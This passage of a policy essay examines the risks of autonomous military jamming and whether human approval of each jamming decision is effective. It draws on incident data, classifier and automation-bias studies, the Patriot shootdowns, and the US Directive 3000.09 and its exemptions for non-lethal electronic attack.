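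EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, and a quarter of them occurred during approach, when an aircraft has the least height and time to spare, according to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026). That would be about 1,500 incidents.

Yet very few flights end in an accident. IATA (2026) recorded 51 accidents of all kinds among 38.7 million flights in 2025, a slightly lower rate than in 2024. Crews have other instruments, ground beacons and controllers with radar, and these evidently keep flights safe in nearly all cases of interference. A single transmission is therefore unlikely to bring down an airliner. The risk comes from repeated jamming across very many flights and from weakening the backups. EASA and EUROCONTROL say that in very severe cases, interference has even disrupted the flights that check the calibration of ground beacons.

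At sea, interference increased most sharply with the war in Iran. On the war's first day, 28 February 2026, it disrupted the navigation of more than 1,100 commercial ships, and some ships' instruments showed them at airports or at a nuclear power plant. Hunt (2026), in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, takes that figure from the shipping intelligence firm Windward and cites Lloyd's List Intelligence's finding that each event typically lasted three to four hours. A ship in a narrow strait can run aground or hit another ship in much less time.

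The problem has continued, though its size depends on what is counted. By 28 August, ships had sent 618 reports of interference to UKMTO, the British military's shipping-security office, only 24 of them in the previous 30 days (*Voluntary Reporting Area Overview*, 2026). But UKMTO counted 26,358 anomalous positions in ships' tracking broadcasts in the last seven days alone. Reporting is voluntary, and crews that meet interference every day may stop reporting it. UKMTO still judged physical attack to be the greater concern around the Strait of Hormuz, where it had recorded 23 projectile strikes since 6 July.

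Most of this interference also results from human decisions. IATA calls armed forces the most significant source of deliberate, debilitating interference with civil aviation. The navigation expert Ramsey Faragher told Lloyd's List that, in the Gulf, Iran seemed to be trying to prevent use of the strait while neighbouring countries had "turned on their drone defences". Some of those defences may jam automatically when they detect a drone, though neither Faragher nor Windward addresses this. Even if they do, governments decided to run them beside a shipping lane.

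The jamming in the Gulf also shows a weakness in checking one decision at a time. An officer who asks whether a single drone defence will endanger shipping may reasonably answer no. If dozens of officers on several sides give the same answer, their combined jamming causes the confusion that ships met in the strait, even though none of them decided to cause it.

### Jamming one's own side

Friendly forces are the people most likely to be near a jammer and to share its frequencies. In *The Russian Air War and Ukrainian Requirements for Air Defence* (2022), Bronk, Reynolds and Watling of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, report that Russian jamming hampered Ukrainian air-defence radars at the start of the invasion that February. But it also disrupted the advancing Russian troops' communications so badly that Russian commanders had to cut it back within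 days, which helped the Ukrainian air defences to recover.

Russian commanders made those decisions. The problem was poor coordination between the jamming units and the troops they were meant to support. American forces had earlier experienced a milder version of this problem with the jammers they carried against roadside bombs. A restricted frequency list helps prevent it, but only for the frequencies planners included and only while the list is up to date.

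A more recent, less damaging example involved aircraft of the Coast Guard, an armed service, at Reagan National. According to the FAA, another federal agency's equipment gave their crews false commands.

In February 2026, the US military used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, that turned out to belong to US Customs and Border Protection. A jammer could easily make the same mistake. The agency had not told the military that it was flying there, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands Federal Agencies Immediately Address Coordination Failures*. Officials from the departments involved acknowledged serious failures of coordination. As with the convoy's drone, the radio signal alone might not have revealed the owner, though the military might have found out by telephone.

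Software can also jam friendly drones by mistake, and do it faster than a person. A jammer that recognises types of link will treat two identical drones alike, whichever side is flying them. If it jams every link of that type without human approval, one missing entry in its list of friendly flights can bring down a whole unit's drones before anyone asks why they are falling. A person who approves each target has a chance to notice the mistake after the first drone is jammed.

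### Jamming that looks like the start of a nuclear attack

The worst outcome anyone attributes to jamming has never happened. It depends on how an opponent interprets the loss of a system with both nuclear and conventional uses. For example, satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch warn a government of nuclear attack and can also warn troops of conventional missiles. Some communications satellites and long-range radars also have both uses.

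The nuclear policy scholar James Acton described the danger in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). Suppose one side in a conventional war interferes with the satellite link that carries its opponent's missile warnings, so that its own short-range missiles arrive undetected. The opponent also loses some of its ability to detect nuclear launches. It cannot tell what the motive is, and it knows that anyone planning a nuclear first strike would also want to disable its warnings beforehand. Its leaders may then disperse their nuclear weapons or put them on higher alert, which the first side could mistake for preparation to attack. In the extreme case, leaders who fear they are about to lose their nuclear weapons might use them.

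The 2018 US *Nuclear Posture Review* listed attacks on nuclear command, control and warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that could lead the United States to consider a nuclear response. It did not specify whether temporary jamming would count as such an attack.

A sceptic can reply that jamming is a weak signal of a first strike, because it is temporary, it normally leaves other sensors working, and a serious attempt to disarm a nuclear power would mean attacking many systems at once. Leaders also have overwhelming reasons to wait for better evidence before doing something suicidal. Although GPS satellites carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions, armed forces jam GPS receivers every day without anyone treating it as a prelude to nuclear war. Local jamming stops receivers in one area from using the signal but does not affect the satellites.

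The sceptic is probably right about an isolated incident in peacetime. But the GPS example is reassuring mainly because the jamming is local and familiar, and interference with a warning satellite would be neither. The argument about other sensors is also weaker during a war, when some of them may already be damaged. Warning systems use one kind of sensor to check another, with radars confirming what satellites report. If one is jammed, operators can't use it to discover that an alarm from the other is false.

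There has been no actual case, so nobody can say from experience whether a person or a machine would be more likely to set this off. But if a machine chose such a target, the jamming side's leaders might not know that their own equipment was responsible. In that case, if the opponent's leaders telephoned to ask what was going on, they would hear an honest denial that sounded like a lie.

### Five actions in order of the harm they could do

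The following ranking applies the five properties to five imagined actions, from least to most dangerous, based on the worst result that could plausibly follow from a mistake. Both the circumstances and the order are assumptions.

| Action | Others who depend on the signal | Spread and duration | Worst lasting result | How an opponent may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A warship on the open sea jams the seeker of an incoming missile | Almost nobody | Narrow; a minute or two | Little, unless a friendly ship or aircraft is close | Self-defence |
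| 2. A convoy jams one drone link near a town | Perhaps a local company or the ambulance service | A few streets; ten minutes | An injury, or a death if an emergency call fails | A local skirmish |
| 3. A unit jams every link of that type around the town | Companies, rescue teams and friendly drone crews | The whole town; a day | Several deaths, or a friendly unit left blind | Preparation for a local attack |
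| 4. A coastal state jams satellite navigation around a port and an airport | Ships, aircraft, telephone networks | Tens or hundreds of kilometres; hours | A crash or a collision at sea | Defence against drones, or an attempt to close the port |
| 5. A force jams a satellite that also provides nuclear warning | The opponent's nuclear command | Possibly worldwide; minutes may be enough | Nuclear war | Possible preparation for a first strike |

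The second and third actions may use the same technique, but in the third nobody has looked at the individual links, so a single wrong assumption affects all of them. In a real case similar to the second, the Secret Service jammed a drone at an Army-Navy football game that the president attended, according to CBS News' *Secret Service's deputy head says drone swarms are a "huge problem"*. A crowd makes it more harmful to jam by mistake and also to jam too late, because an armed drone could kill many people.

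The order of the last two is debatable. Jamming of the fourth kind disrupts ships and aircraft most weeks, while the fifth would probably pass without disaster, so the fourth ranks first by the harm expected in an ordinary month. The fifth ranks first if the purpose is to decide which action most needs a person's judgement, because nobody could correct that mistake afterwards.

The jamming decisions that can do more harm also tend to allow more time. The warship has perhaps 80 seconds and could be lost if it delays, while a force would normally have hours or days to consider jamming a satellite. The difficult cases combine a short window with a crowded setting. If the same warship meets the same missile in the Strait of Hormuz, with tankers on both sides and airliners overhead, it has no more time, but jamming could harm many more people.

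## The argument for a human check, and whether a person can perform it

The captain of that warship in the strait has a good reason to want a second opinion before jamming, and an equally good reason not to wait for one. The argument for asking a person has four premises:

1. Some jamming can do grave harm.
2. Machines will sometimes fail to recognise those cases.
3. A person would catch enough of the failures.
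4. The harm avoided exceeds the cost of waiting.

The disrupted aircraft, ships and friendly radars leave little doubt about the first. Nobody can settle the fourth in general, because it depends on how much harm a delay does in a particular engagement, which has to be calculated. Most of the disagreement is about how often machines fail and whether a person would notice.

The premises also have to be true of the same decisions. If an officer catches dozens of harmless mistakes but misses the one that jams the ambulances' radios, the check has done little to protect the town.

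### How signal classifiers fail

A classifier is software that sorts signals into types or matches them to particular transmitters. Classification gets harder as the signal gets weaker relative to the noise. Engineers express the ratio of signal to noise in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the two are equally strong, at 10 dB the signal is ten times stronger, and at 25 dB it is about 300 times stronger.

*BladeSEI* (White, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could tell apart 12 radio transmitters of the same model using only tiny differences in their hardware. A jammer would face a similar problem if the electricity company and the enemy flew the same make of drone. The best classifier scored above 0.98 at 25 dB, on a scale where 1 is perfect. At 10 dB it scored 0.71 on one kind of pulse and 0.57 on another, and at 0 dB it was close to guessing. The conditions were also easier than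 on a battlefield, because the transmitters were in a chamber that absorbs echoes and the software was trained and tested on pulses from the same recording session.

The simpler task of recognising a signal's modulation, the way it carries information, is also harder when the signal is weak. *Automatic Modulation Classification via Green Machine Learning* (2026) reports that a new lightweight classifier was 66.14% accurate overall but 43.41% accurate on signals weaker than the noise, where it still did better than the methods it was compared with.

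Unfamiliar conditions can reduce a classifier's accuracy more than noise does. In *CorteXforge*, Joly, Cardoso and Gorce (2026) trained a classifier on a widely used collection of computer-generated signals. It correctly identified 61.4% of further signals from that collection, but only 23.2% of real transmissions of the same 24 modulation types. Guessing would score about 4%. Stronger signals did not clearly help, so noise cannot be the main explanation. Retraining on real signals did improve accuracy, which could help a force that can record an opponent's signals in advance.

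Published accuracy figures can hide this weakness. Researchers often cut a few long recordings into thousands of short pieces, train the software on some and test it on the rest. The software can then score well by recognising the background of a recording it was trained on. In *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, Shulman (2026) measured this effect on software that distinguishes two models of drone. Its score fell from 0.74 to 0.46, no better than chance, when he tested it on whole recordings left out of training. He had only eight recordings of the two drones, so 0.46 is a poor forecast of how any particular product would score. The drop is still a good reason to ask how a manufacturer obtained a figure of 99%.

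The loss is not always so steep. In *Seeing Radio* (2026), a model that interprets pictures of signals fell from 89.55% to 78.90% when its developers left 16 modulation types out of its training, but they kept those types on the list of possible answers. A truly new signal would not be on a jammer's list, and a classifier without an "unknown" option has to put it in a class it already has, as Al-Jarrah and Alsusa (2026) point out in *Conditional-Hierarchical Open-Set Deep Learning for Robust Radio Signals Intelligence*. One of their classifiers separated radar from civilian communications almost perfectly, but they had simulated the two groups at different sampling rates and over different ranges of noise, so it may have learned those differences instead.

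A confidence score offers less protection than it seems to. It usually measures which known class fits best, and it can be high even when none fits well. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026), software that classified photographs of birds wrongly accepted 16.3% of the unfamiliar samples as known species, but 44.2% of the unfamiliar samples it had scored at 0.9 or higher. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports a related problem in radar, where error estimates based on a detector's own confidence are too low when conditions change. An armed force that judged its jammers by their confidence would therefore underestimate their errors after moving them somewhere new.

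An opponent can also cause errors on purpose. Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, transmitted specially designed interference next to a drone. Five detectors that had missed between 0.2% and 9.6% of the drone's signals then missed between 71.5% and 100%. They still detected most signals from other drones, so an operator watching the screen would have had no sign of a fault. The drone was idling in an office, at most seven metres from the receiver, so the result may not carry over to a battlefield. Xu and Li (2025), in *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting*, made one transmitter pass for another in over 95% of attempts. This could lead a jammer to ignore an enemy transmitter or jam a friendly one.

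Engineers can partly remedy this by letting the classifier decline to answer. Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *ELC*, tried this on simulated radar pulses. When the classifier declined the fifth of cases that were most doubtful, the share of correct answers among the rest rose by up to 46% on the weakest signals. They say the classifier itself had not improved. It had only become better at showing which of its answers to distrust, which is useful if somebody is available to look at them.

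If hostile drones are rare, most of even an accurate classifier's proposals to jam can be wrong. Suppose that 1,000 drone links appear around the convoy's town in a week, ten of them hostile, and that the software recognises 90% of the hostile links and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag nine hostile drones and about 50 harmless ones. About five out of six of its proposals to jam would therefore be wrong, even though it classified about 95% of all the links correctly.

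None of these tests used a jammer in military service, which may have been trained on much better data, so they cannot show how often one would make a mistake. They do show that errors cluster among weak, new and falsified signals, which are common in war. The second premise has firmer support. No classifier in these experiments was built to identify who else relied on a frequency, so a jammer with a perfect classifier would still jam the ambulances. Engineers could help the jammer recognise more of the dangerous cases by giving it maps, flight lists and the restricted frequency list, but it would still depend on people keeping those lists up to date.

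### What the officer can check against

An officer's screen might show a proposal to jam with a label, a confidence score, a location and a predicted area of effect. Some of these depend more than others on the conclusion the officer is supposed to check.

| On the screen | Where it comes from | Could it reveal a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| "Hostile drone link" | The classifier | No, it is the claim in question |
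| "85%" | The same classifier | A low score is a warning, but a high one proves little |
| Location of the transmitter | Measurements of the signal's direction | Yes, if the officer knows who is supposed to be there |
| Predicted area of effect | The jammer's power and direction, and a model of the ground | Not about who is flying the drone, but it can show who else would lose a signal |

The location is only partly independent of the label, because both may come from the same receiver. If the software has mixed up two signals, both may be wrong. Still, a location in the electricity company's yard would make an officer think again, whatever the label. The predicted area of effect doesn't depend on the label. An officer who lays it over a map of the town can see that it covers the ambulance station without knowing anything about the drone. So the officer may be better able to judge the harm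 than the identification.

An experiment on the supervision of uncrewed vehicles supports this ranking. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that people who saw the machine's confidence were no faster, and used its advice no more accurately, than people who did not. People used the advice more accurately when the display showed more of the basis for it. Some earlier studies found that graded warnings help people who are doing a second task at the same time. An officer in a moving convoy has several other tasks, so a confidence score might at least help the officer choose which proposal to look at first.

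The table omits the two most useful items, a camera picture and a current list of friendly and local flights, because the jammer's receiver cannot supply them. If the designers leave them out, the officer has to ask for them by radio, which takes time.

### Agreeing with a wrong machine

Evidence on the screen is of no use if the officer accepts the machine's label without looking at the evidence. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, and some of the clearest measurements of it come from medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when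 the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

These were specialists looking at the original image, which showed evidence that the machine was wrong. But the machine was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and a product with that error rate might soon lose its users' trust in a real hospital, so the figures probably overstate what happens there. This is less reassuring for jamming, because an officer may never find out that an earlier identification was wrong.

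Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, studied a situation closer to the officer's. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both pictures showed the same person. Participants answered alone, then saw a recognition system's answer and could change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Seeing its answer made them more accurate at every duration, most of all in the 2-second trials. But when the system was wrong, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones, so some had switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one. The researchers expected this to happen most in the 2-second trials but did not find that it did, so a few more seconds will not necessarily make an officer harder to mislead.

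On average, people with the system's help were less accurate than the system alone, which is more awkward for anyone who wants a human check. They missed many of its mistakes and overruled some of its correct answers, so the third premise has to count both kinds of error. Suppose, for illustration, that a jammer makes 100 proposals, ten of them wrong, and the officer refuses three of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The check has prevented three wrongful jammings and let four or five real threats through. It may still be worthwhile if the wrongful jammings would have been much worse than the missed threats, but it isn't obviously so.

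The faces experiment tested approval more than verification. Participants learned the system's answer only after the photographs had gone, so they could not look again. They also had no information that the system lacked. An officer with a flight list has information that the classifier lacks, so there is no reason to expect the officer and classifier together to do worse than the classifier alone.

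Military training may help as well. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, an imaginary target to identify, and then advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public who had done the same task. This only weakly supports the third premise, because the cadets were answering a survey for a small amount of course credit, not working under fire, and the comparison cannot show that their training made the difference.

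Kahn and colleagues also warn against the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Their example is the Vincennes, where by their account the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the airliner and the crew overrode it. This is hard to reconcile with the naval officer's statement that Aegis left identification to people, but either way a crew under stress reached the wrong conclusion although better information was available. Telling officers to be more suspicious of the machine would make such mistakes more common.

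### Long watches and the Patriot shootdowns

An officer on the loop may wait for hours before anything goes wrong. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this kind of waiting in the 1940s because radar operators on long patrols were missing submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps for two hours, and were told to press a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about one in six double steps in the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

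People monitor automation less well when it is consistently reliable. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people worked on two parts of a simulated flying task while an automatic system managed the engines. They caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied and 33% when it stayed constant. People who had only the engines to watch noticed nearly all the failures, so the problem seems to be where people put their attention when they are busy. Kahn and colleagues cite a later review by Lyell and Coiera, which similarly found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

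This has an odd effect on the third premise. Suppose a jammer is wrong in 10% of its proposals and its supervisor catches 80% of the mistakes, so that two wrong proposals in every hundred get through. If engineers then cut the error rate to 2%, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only 30% of the mistakes, 1.4 in every hundred get through. The machine would make a fifth as many mistakes, but the convoy and the town would be only slightly safer.

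Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, recommend mixing simulated events into quiet watches to keep operators alert. Except when almost no time remains, they also prefer "management by consent", in which the machine waits for agreement, to "management by exception", in which it goes ahead unless somebody objects. Their essay reports no experiment, but the advice fits the findings about attention.

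On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the crew of an American Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes on radars. The Tornado did not answer the Patriot's electronic identification request, probably because of a fault. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. The inquiry thought that if they had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

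Ten days later another Patriot crew shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile.

The Patriot crew had a minute, twice the 30 seconds that the convoy's officer has to read and decide. Besides being short of time, they had little evidence from outside the Patriot and had not learned to look for it. Carlson, on the Sides, had watched how the airliner behaved. The Patriot crew could have watched their target in the same way for a few more seconds, though they might have been killed while waiting if the missile had been real.

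The number of friendly aircraft mattered too. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units. That gave the system millions of opportunities to mistake a friend for an enemy, so even a tiny error rate made a death likely. The board criticised the system's largely automatic operation and wanted crews to have more control. Jammers near a town full of civilian transmitters would also have many opportunities for error, though most of their mistakes would do much less harm.

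### Rubber-stamping

Critics of human review conclude that it is a formality at high speed. The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that if reviewers repeat the machine's work, the force loses the speed it acquired the machine for, and if they don't, there is little point in having them. A reviewer who approves decisions without checking them delays every action and prevents no mistakes, which is worse than either full autonomy or a real check.

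One of its examples is Lavender, software the Israeli military used to identify suspected combatants in Gaza. The magazines +972 and Local Call reported that operators under heavy pressure approved names they could not verify. Kahn and colleagues think that the first reports, which described reviews lasting seconds, were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, a stricter rule from commanders would have changed the results more than a slower review by the same operators.

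The other example involves no AI. Microsoft employed engineers in China to maintain cloud systems for the US government, and "digital escorts" in the United States entered the engineers' changes for them. The escorts often lacked the skill to spot a bad change, so more time would not have helped them. An officer who knows nothing about drone links would have a similar problem checking a machine's decision to jam.

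American diplomats have said in talks on autonomous weapons that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little or no judgment, even with full control of the weapon (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*).

The dilemma doesn't always hold, however, because checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. An officer can use a map to confirm that a transmitter is not in the electricity company's yard, without analysing the signal again. The Cipher Brief article allows for this, and recommends slowing the machine down or narrowing its task until a person can properly review its decisions.

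A jammer might have to send only a fraction of its proposals to a person. If the software makes 600 proposals an hour, one officer has six seconds for each. At 30 seconds each, the officer can check at most 120 an hour, or one in five, with no time to rest. The force could use more officers, accept fewer proposals, or let the machine act alone on the other four-fifths. Rabie and colleagues' classifier happened to set aside the same proportion, its most doubtful fifth. But a person who sees only the doubtful cases will never see the mistakes made with high confidence, and the bird photographs suggest there may be many.

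Narrowing can also mean asking a smaller question. An officer can answer "Approve jamming?" by reflex, but must look up the answer to "Is any friendly or local aircraft listed within 500 metres of this position?" Two experiments from other fields tested something similar. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court cases one legal requirement at a time. With an AI assistant, their accuracy rose by 6.0% and the time they spent on each requirement fell by more than 25%. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found the agent's errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

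Better design therefore seems to improve speed more reliably than accuracy, and it is dangerous for someone who authorises jamming to become more confident without becoming more accurate. Neither experiment involved a deadline of seconds or an opponent trying to deceive the reviewer.

A force can test whether its reviewing officers are rubber-stamping by slipping known false proposals into exercises, as airports do with images of weapons in luggage scanners, and counting how many they refuse. It should also count the correct proposals they refuse. If officers approve nearly everything, false or not, the force has no effective human check on those decisions, even if they count as human decisions under its procedures.

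### Answering for a mistake

Some people would want a human to decide even if machines made fewer mistakes. They argue that when jamming kills a patient, the family and the courts need someone who can explain the decision and take the blame, and that software can do neither. Better classifiers cannot refute this argument because it does not depend on error rates, but it holds only if the person exercised real judgment in making the decision.

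Suppose a missile-warning officer has three seconds to decide whether to jam a signal. The screen shows "hostile seeker, 85%", and the officer presses the button. The signal came from a rescue helicopter's radar, and with that radar jammed, the helicopter flies into a cliff. Is the officer responsible?

Three seconds is enough time to react, and even to refuse, but as the driving experiments suggest, it is not enough to find out anything that would justify a refusal. The officer could not have known about the helicopter and did what the training required, so blaming the officer would give the family the wrong person to hold responsible. Other people, who had weeks to decide, left rescue flights off the screen, accepted 85% as good enough, and chose to have the jammer switched on near a rescue route.

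The Cipher Brief article reaches much the same conclusion, and moves responsibility to developers, testers, commanders and the officials who approved the system. This risks what *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) calls diffusion of responsibility. If twenty people each made a small part of the decision, each can blame the others. Annett and Giordano want decision logs that auditors can examine, and they accept that a person may exercise judgment through a system's design as well as at the moment of action. A log would be of limited use unless one named commander gave permission to jam and had the time and information to refuse it.

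The officer's position changes after the first three seconds. If the helicopter's crew radio for help and the jamming continues for another four minutes, the officer has had time to understand the situation and can stop it. Letting the jamming continue is then a decision for which the officer can fairly be held accountable. A force that wants accountable operators should therefore give them evidence of the jamming's effects and a working stop control, and shouldn't pretend that they chose the target.

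So the argument from accountability supports human judgment at some point before the harm, but it does not show that someone must approve each transmission. Where a hurried approval would make errors more frequent, requiring one would mean accepting more deaths in order to have somebody to blame, even though a commander could have taken responsibility beforehand without delaying the transmission.

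### If the opponent does not wait

The remaining objection is that an opponent who skips human checks will win. A 30-second check does handicap a force that has to choose a new target before a person can finish examining it. This can happen when a missile is too fast for a person but not for the machine, when the opponent fires a salvo, or when the opponent keeps switching drones.

The objection is weak in a planned mission, against a lone drone, or in a contest over one radio link, because a single human decision can cover each of these cases. People have time for a long discussion before jamming a satellite that carries nuclear warnings, and an opponent's willingness to jam one without discussion doesn't justify doing the same.

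A jammer that responds automatically to anything resembling a hostile link gives the opponent some control over it, a risk that comparisons of speed tend to leave out. A cheap decoy could make the jammer transmit, and so reveal its position or disrupt its own side's radios. The deceptions by Gazit and colleagues and by Xu and Li suggest that such tricks are possible, though both worked under test conditions. A human check guards against them only if the officer has evidence other than the signal, because a good decoy will look just as hostile to a person who sees only the machine's label.

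How much a force gives up by dropping the human check depends on where it is fighting. A warship that jams a missile on the open sea without human approval puts almost nobody else at risk, so its captain loses little by dropping the check. When a force is defending a crowded port against a salvo, its officers will not have time to examine each missile, and a mistaken identification could blind the ships and aircraft around them. Someone who knows which ships and flights will be there therefore has to decide what to jam, and how widely, before the first missile appears.

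## What law and policy require

No treaty or published US policy requires a person to approve each act of jamming. Governments have written rules, mostly with missiles and bombs in mind, that call for human judgment at some stage, a legal review of the weapon and care for civilians. A commander can still use rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) to insist on approving every transmission, but armed forces rarely publish these rules.

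### The American directive in 2012 and 2023

The US policy that bears most directly on autonomous jammers is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. Both versions normally require three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it, but they exempt several kinds of weapon from this review.

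In 2012, the Department of Defense wrote that autonomous weapons may apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, "such as some forms of electronic attack", against materiel (equipment, as opposed to people). Non-kinetic force works without a bullet, blast or collision. These weapons went through the ordinary approval process for military purchases. The department did not specify which forms of electronic attack it meant, but jamming is the obvious candidate.

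The Department of Defense's 2023 directive still lists autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel among those that don't need senior review, but it no longer includes the 2012 example. The practical difference from the open permission of 2012 is probably small, because that permission also worked by exempting such weapons from senior review. One defence official called the new version "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (2023).

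Another deletion matters if an opponent breaks the data link to the convoy's aircraft. The 2012 directive required designers to ensure that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms would not start selecting their own targets if they lost their link. The 2023 version omits that sentence. A jammer designed to choose targets after losing its link would still have an autonomous mode, so it would not be exempt from senior review as a semi-autonomous weapon, though it might be exempt as a non-lethal one.

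### What an exempt jammer still needs

A jammer that skips the senior review must still comply with the rest of the directive. The jammer's designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a duty that covers every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, lethal or not. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive does not require a human in the loop. A captain who switches on a ship's jammer after considering who else is nearby could plausibly have exercised appropriate judgment over everything it does in the next hour. That reading would be harder to defend for a jammer left running beside a town for a day.

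The more specific duties are easier to apply. Developers must test the jammer in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. Operators need training, a display they can understand and a clear procedure for switching the system off. Lawyers must review its purchase and any modification for consistency with the law of war. Officials should record why the jammer is exempt, before development and again before it enters service.

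The duty to limit time and place is probably the most useful one for the people in the town. The jammer has to complete its engagements within the period and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or get an operator's input before continuing. An order to jam drone links within two kilometres for ten minutes would give the machine limits it could check. But the signal can spread beyond that area. If designers limited only where the target may be, the jammer could comply with the order and still block an ambulance's radio three kilometres away.

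The exemption removes one valuable check. Before a weapon is developed, officials in the senior review must verify that its design and intended use account for risks to non-targets. Nobody at that level has to verify this for an exempt jammer.

The directive's testing rules are also hard to apply to systems that learn during a mission. The directive requires testing of changes made after a weapon's initial operational tests, and the Pentagon's chief tester can order further tests of each new "operating state". When a jammer works out a new response in flight, there is no time for either kind of test. The directive does not specify whether each new response counts as a change. Officials could treat the learning process as the thing they tested and each new response as a product of it, which is close to what Haigh recommends. If they instead treated every new response as a change, in-flight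 learning would be nearly impossible to use.

The Pentagon does not always follow its own AI guidelines. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials working on ten of more than 300 military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and the survey was not about jammers. But the monitoring result matters for jammers, because continuous monitoring would reveal that one had begun to behave differently in a new place.

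### An exemption that refers to the wrong rules

The 2023 exemption covers non-lethal force used "in accordance with" another directive, 3000.03E, the Department of Defense's *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013). That directive does not apply to certain electronic warfare capabilities, including jamming, radio-frequency countermeasures and deception. To exempt an autonomous jammer, an official must therefore claim that it complies with a policy that does not cover jammers.

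On a strict reading, the exemption does not cover autonomous jammers, so they need senior review unless another exemption applies. The drafting offers some support for this reading. The 2023 directive has the words "where applicable" before the reference to the non-lethal weapons policy in its passage on legal reviews, but not in the exemption. It also omits the earlier mention of electronic attack. On this reading, the exemption would still cover other devices, such as a microwave device that stalls a car's engine.

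On a looser reading, a jammer needs to comply only with the parts of the non-lethal policy that apply to it, and it qualifies because none do. A flow chart in the 2023 directive favours this reading. Its only test is whether a weapon applies non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, and it does not mention the non-lethal policy. The history also favours this reading. The 2012 drafters referred to a non-lethal weapons policy from 1996, and five months later the department replaced that policy. The 2023 drafters may have updated the reference without noticing what the newer policy excluded.

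The department probably uses the looser reading, since an official described the 2023 changes as minor and a new senior review for jammers would not have been minor. Outsiders can't confirm this. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the department has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so a manufacturer could argue that it does not cover a drone carrying only a jammer. If that argument succeeded, even the duty to allow for human judgment would not apply. But the 2012 drafters had no reason to mention electronic attack if they thought a jammer could never be a weapon.

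The two readings give different answers in fewer cases than one might expect:

| Arrangement | Category in the 2023 directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| An officer selects each drone link and the jammer does the rest | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A warship's jammer responds to incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | Supervised defence of a crewed platform against urgent or mass attack | No |
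| A jammer attacks every link of one type around a town by itself | Autonomous, and exempt only if the non-lethal exemption covers jamming | Yes on the strict reading, no on the looser one |

Nobody has to approve each transmission in any of these cases, even if senior officials review the system. The last row matters because a machine is choosing targets among civilians. The exemption depends on the kind of force and target, not on the harm that could follow. A loose reading would also exempt an autonomous system that jammed a satellite carrying nuclear warnings, because the satellite is equipment and jamming it is not in itself lethal or kinetic.

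### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to revise the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days to update it and called for annual reviews after that. Trump wanted faster adoption of AI and fewer "unnecessary barriers" to deploying it, within the existing chain of command.

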